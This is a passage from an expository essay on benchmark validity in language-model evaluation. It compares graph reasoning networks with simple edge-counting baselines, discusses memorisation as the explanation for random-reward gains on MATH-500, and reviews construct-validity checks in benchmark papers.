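Another useful control is to run the simple method on the changed questions. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises so that the correct label changed, they also tested a classifier that reads both sentences as a collection of short word sequences. It got 16% of the edited SNLI pairs right, while RoBERTa averaged about 73%. Part of this gap is by design, since they chose some of the examples because the classifier had originally got them right. Still, the low score shows that the edits didn't introduce an easy new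 clue in the wording.

Audits need a control for harmless errors, because a judge that treats every mistake as a sign of a lucky guess can mistake a valid argument for one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct answer but a mistake in the reasoning. In 22 of them, the argument for the answer was still valid: eight of the mistakes were in exploratory passages or were repaired before the end, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. The other two solutions lacked a valid argument.

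A system that passes every test in the table may still rely on a shortcut that nobody thought of. Feng and colleagues compare these tests to hypothesis testing, since each one checks for a particular suspected shortcut. They add that anyone who could list every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

### How much of the gain does the counter recover?

The comparison between QA-GNN and the hard counter, which only tallies edges by type, gives a simple way to measure how much of a gain a plain method can reproduce:

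share of gain = (simple method − baseline) / (complex method − baseline)

The figures that Wang and colleagues published for CommonsenseQA's in-house test set give these shares:

| Added to the language model | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of QA-GNN's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.69% | – | – |
| QA-GNN | 73.41% | 4.72 | 100% |
| Hard counter, one step | 73.62% | 4.93 | 104% |
| Hard counter, two steps | 74.13% | 5.44 | 115% |

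The two-step counter recovers 115% of QA-GNN's gain. The extra 15% means little, because QA-GNN's runs have a standard deviation of 0.92 points. If scores vary normally, a single QA-GNN run would beat a single run of the counter about one time in five. Even if QA-GNN's true average were one standard deviation higher, at 74.33%, the counter would still recover 96% of its gain. On the development questions, the counter recovers 151%. Ratios of small differences are unstable, so it is best to report the gains themselves as well.

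A gain supports an explanation only if the gain would be less likely were the explanation false. The counter gains just as much without following chains, so QA-GNN's gain doesn't support the claim that it reasons by following them. That claim has to rest on the other evidence from QA-GNN's designers, such as the results on negation.

The calculation doesn't prove that QA-GNN counts. Out of 1,000 questions, the language model would get about 687 right. QA-GNN would add 47 and the counter would add 54, but these could be mostly the same questions or entirely different ones. Putting both modules into one system would help distinguish these cases. The combined score should stay near 74% if the modules draw on the same information, but could approach 79% if they help on different questions. Two modules often do better than one just because their random errors differ, so the right comparison is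 a system with two separately trained counters.

### The experiment that would decide it

A better test would change the graph so that counting and following chains lead to different answers, much as Pfungst moved his head at the wrong moment for Clever Hans. Researchers could take a trained QA-GNN, freeze it and edit the graphs of the test questions in two ways:

| Edit | Expected effect on a counter | Expected effect on a network that follows chains |
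|---|---|---|
| Break the chains but keep every count | None | Accuracy falls |
| Keep the chains but add stray edges to a wrong option | It moves towards that option | Little or none |

For the first edit, a program would swap the end points of two edges that have the same relation and join the same types of node. If "crab" is linked to "sea" and "beach" to "sand", the swap links "crab" to "sand" and "beach" to "sea". The number of edges of each type stays the same, so the counter's score can't change. The program would repeat this until no outside concept joined the question to the answer, and would skip questions whose graphs have too few edges to allow it.

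A frozen network might also fail because the edited graphs look unlike the ones it was trained on. Researchers could test this by making the same number of swaps without breaking the chains. If accuracy drops only when chains break, QA-GNN follows them, even though the benchmark doesn't require it. If neither kind of swap lowers accuracy but adding irrelevant edges does, counting becomes by far the most likely explanation. Neither the paper by Wang and colleagues nor the QA-GNN paper reports such an experiment.

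### When the tests disagree

Two of the tests seem to conflict on OpenBookQA. When Raman and colleagues deleted all but ten edges from the graph, the accuracy of MHGRN, another graph network, hardly changed. Yet the Graph Soft Counter, which gets all its information about the facts from the graph's edges, gains 5.5 points on the same dataset.

A noise input helps to explain this. Besides setting MHGRN's output to zero, Raman and colleagues tried replacing it with random numbers, and in another test they fed the network random numbers in place of its concepts and relations. The share of the original gain that survives is easy to calculate from their scores:

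| MHGRN at test time | CommonsenseQA | Share kept | OpenBookQA | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 57.21% | 100% | 68.00% | 100% |
| Random concepts and relations | 54.03% | 16% | 64.85% | 48% |
| Random output | 52.48% | None | 65.90% | 65% |
| Output of zeros | 53.99% | 15% | 66.40% | 73% |

On OpenBookQA, about half to three-quarters of the gain remains even though the network contributes nothing useful. The baseline should therefore be closer to 66.40% than to the language model's 62.00%. Measured from 66.40%, the true graph adds 1.6 points, or eight of the 500 test questions.

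Both results could be right, because the deletion test checks whether one trained network uses the edges, while the counter tests whether edges can help at all. OpenBookQA's edges may hold a clue that the counter uses and MHGRN doesn't. The two experiments also used different language models. But the counter's gain may have the same flaw as MHGRN's, coming from training or a weak baseline rather than from the edges.

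Researchers can use little compute to check where the counter's gain comes from by setting its graph score to zero in a trained system. That score is only added to the language model's score, so removing it doesn't disrupt any later layer. If accuracy then falls from 70.33% to about 64.80%, the gain comes from the edges. If accuracy stays near 70%, the gain comes from a language model that happened to train better in that run.

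### A similar dispute over random rewards

The same reasoning applies to newer claims about reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers. *Spurious Rewards* reports that this training raised the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 29.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. By the formula above, random rewards recover 74% of the gain, although they carry no information about the answers.

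Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, but random rewards produced none. The team also found that the standard chat format had lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500, and much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this.

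Wu and colleagues conclude that memorised problems explain the effect, not Qwen's strength in mathematics. The new problems avoid the leak, but evaluating a long arithmetic expression is a different task from solving a competition problem, and random rewards might help with one and not the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it open. It reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, which fits the memorisation explanation. But it also cites gains in models outside the Qwen family, and a rival theory that the training method amplifies habits the model already has, such as working in the style of computer code. Testing several model families, trained with the same settings, on a much larger set of new competition problems would separate these explanations better than either existing test.

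### When is a simple method a fault?

Even when everyone agrees on how a system gets its answers, they may disagree about whether the method is a fault. Raman and colleagues judge by the intended procedure. They ask whether a system uses a knowledge graph as a person would, and count it against the system if false facts serve it equally well. Feng and colleagues judge by new cases, and say that a model cheats if it scores well using patterns that do not generalise. Ren and colleagues judge by the role a step plays in the solution, so the same technique can be legitimate in one problem and a bypass in another. The three standards often disagree:

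| Method | Intended procedure | New cases | Role in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering 2 to every "how many" question | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Choosing an answer by adding up edges | Fault | Fault if the clue comes from how the wrong options were made | Fault if the question is a test of following chains |
| Solving a quadratic equation by trying whole numbers | Fault if the formula was expected | Fails when the solutions are not whole numbers | Acceptable if trial is an accepted method |
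| Working out 49 × 51 as 50² − 1 | Fault if long multiplication was expected | Works for any two numbers equally far from a third | Acceptable unless the problem tests long multiplication |

Judging a model by whether it follows the intended procedure means judging it by its designer's expectations, which a reliable method can violate. Raman and colleagues themselves note that a system that tolerates a corrupted graph could be useful when clean facts are hard to get. This tolerance, their main finding, is a defect or a strength depending on what one wants from the system.

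Judging by new cases avoids this, but someone has to decide which new cases count, because every rule fails on some. Feng and colleagues also depart from their own standard when they call the word "camera" an unintended clue because it appears useless to people. They base that judgement on how people do the task and didn't test whether the clue works on other photographs.

The role-based standard fits the way teachers mark work, but it depends on knowing what a problem is supposed to test. Ren and colleagues illustrate a bypass with a model that tries numbers until it finds the roots of a quadratic equation. Yet their list of legitimate techniques includes testing trial roots when the check is conclusive, and finding two different roots is conclusive because a quadratic has at most two. Whether the method is a bypass therefore depends only on whether the examiner wanted the formula.

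As with the search for six primes, the right standard depends on what the score is for. A claim that a component reasons along chains of facts is about how it reaches its answers, so it matters if a counting method does equally well, even if that method is reliable. Examiners who apply the role-based standard should state in advance which methods are acceptable.

### Shortcuts as a skill

Some researchers want models to take more shortcuts. *Break the Chain* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating shortcuts only as accidental correlations overlooks the quick methods people use in everyday life and in professions such as medicine. It introduces ShortcutQA, a set of 449 problems (156 analytical, 108 logical and 185 mathematical) from reasoning tests and Chinese university entrance examinations. Each problem has a step-by-step solution and a quick one that uses methods such as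 approximation, substitution or working backwards.

Their argument for brevity is partly mathematical. If a solution has T steps and step t is correct with probability pₜ, the whole solution is correct with probability

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If each step is 95% reliable, a ten-step solution succeeds 60% of the time and a five-step solution 77%. These figures assume that any error makes the final answer wrong and that the model never corrects itself. They also assume that the steps in the shorter solution are just as reliable, although larger steps are often more error-prone.

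The experiments, on models from the GPT-3.5 period, give this idea only weak support. A prompt called "Quick Conclude" raised accuracy on ShortcutQA from 26.79% to 33.93% on analytical problems, from 22.73% to 25.00% on logical ones and from 25.00% to 30.95% on mathematical ones. These percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 56, 88 and 84 problems, but not out of the full 156, 108 and 185, so the tests probably covered only part of the dataset. If so, no category gained more than five correct answers.

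On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, another shortcut prompt raised ChatGPT's average from 65.59% to 80.11%. But the baseline prompt ended with "The answer is", which makes the model more likely to skip its working. With that prompt, ChatGPT scored 32.68% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 74.60% when the prompt included worked examples. A better baseline would probably have made the gain smaller. Ding and colleagues also scored only the answers, so a correct answer on ShortcutQA does not show that the model found the quick solution.

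Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "shortcut." Ding and colleagues defend the kind a student uses to turn 49 × 51 into 50² − 1, which relies on algebra, an ability that a mathematics test should reward. Most critics of benchmarks object to shortcuts that exploit the habits of the people who wrote the questions, as when a program answers 2 to every "how many" question.

### How often benchmark papers check what they measure

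Whether a method counts as a fault depends on what the benchmark claims to measure, so its makers need to define that ability and show that the questions test it. This is the problem of construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and recorded how many included each kind of check:

| Check | Share of papers |
|---|---|
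| Defines the ability being measured | 78.2% |
| Gives any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Compares the task with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Even these figures are generous, because nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concern abilities whose meaning is disputed, and the 53.4% includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' aims better. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

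Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. They advise benchmark makers to define the ability being tested, measure it separately from other skills, sample questions representatively, explain any reuse of old data, prepare for leaked questions, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the link between the score and the ability. They also write that, for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right.

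Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K. Its makers defined the task clearly, wrote new questions and reported repeated runs, but they did not analyse the models' errors or keep a secret set of questions. Bean and colleagues call it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

The checklist covers controlling for unrelated skills and looking for confounding factors in the errors, but it has no item for a partial-input test or a simple baseline. A benchmark could satisfy every item, and a model that only counts could still match a reasoning network on it. Both tests take little work for a benchmark's makers, who already have the questions and answers.
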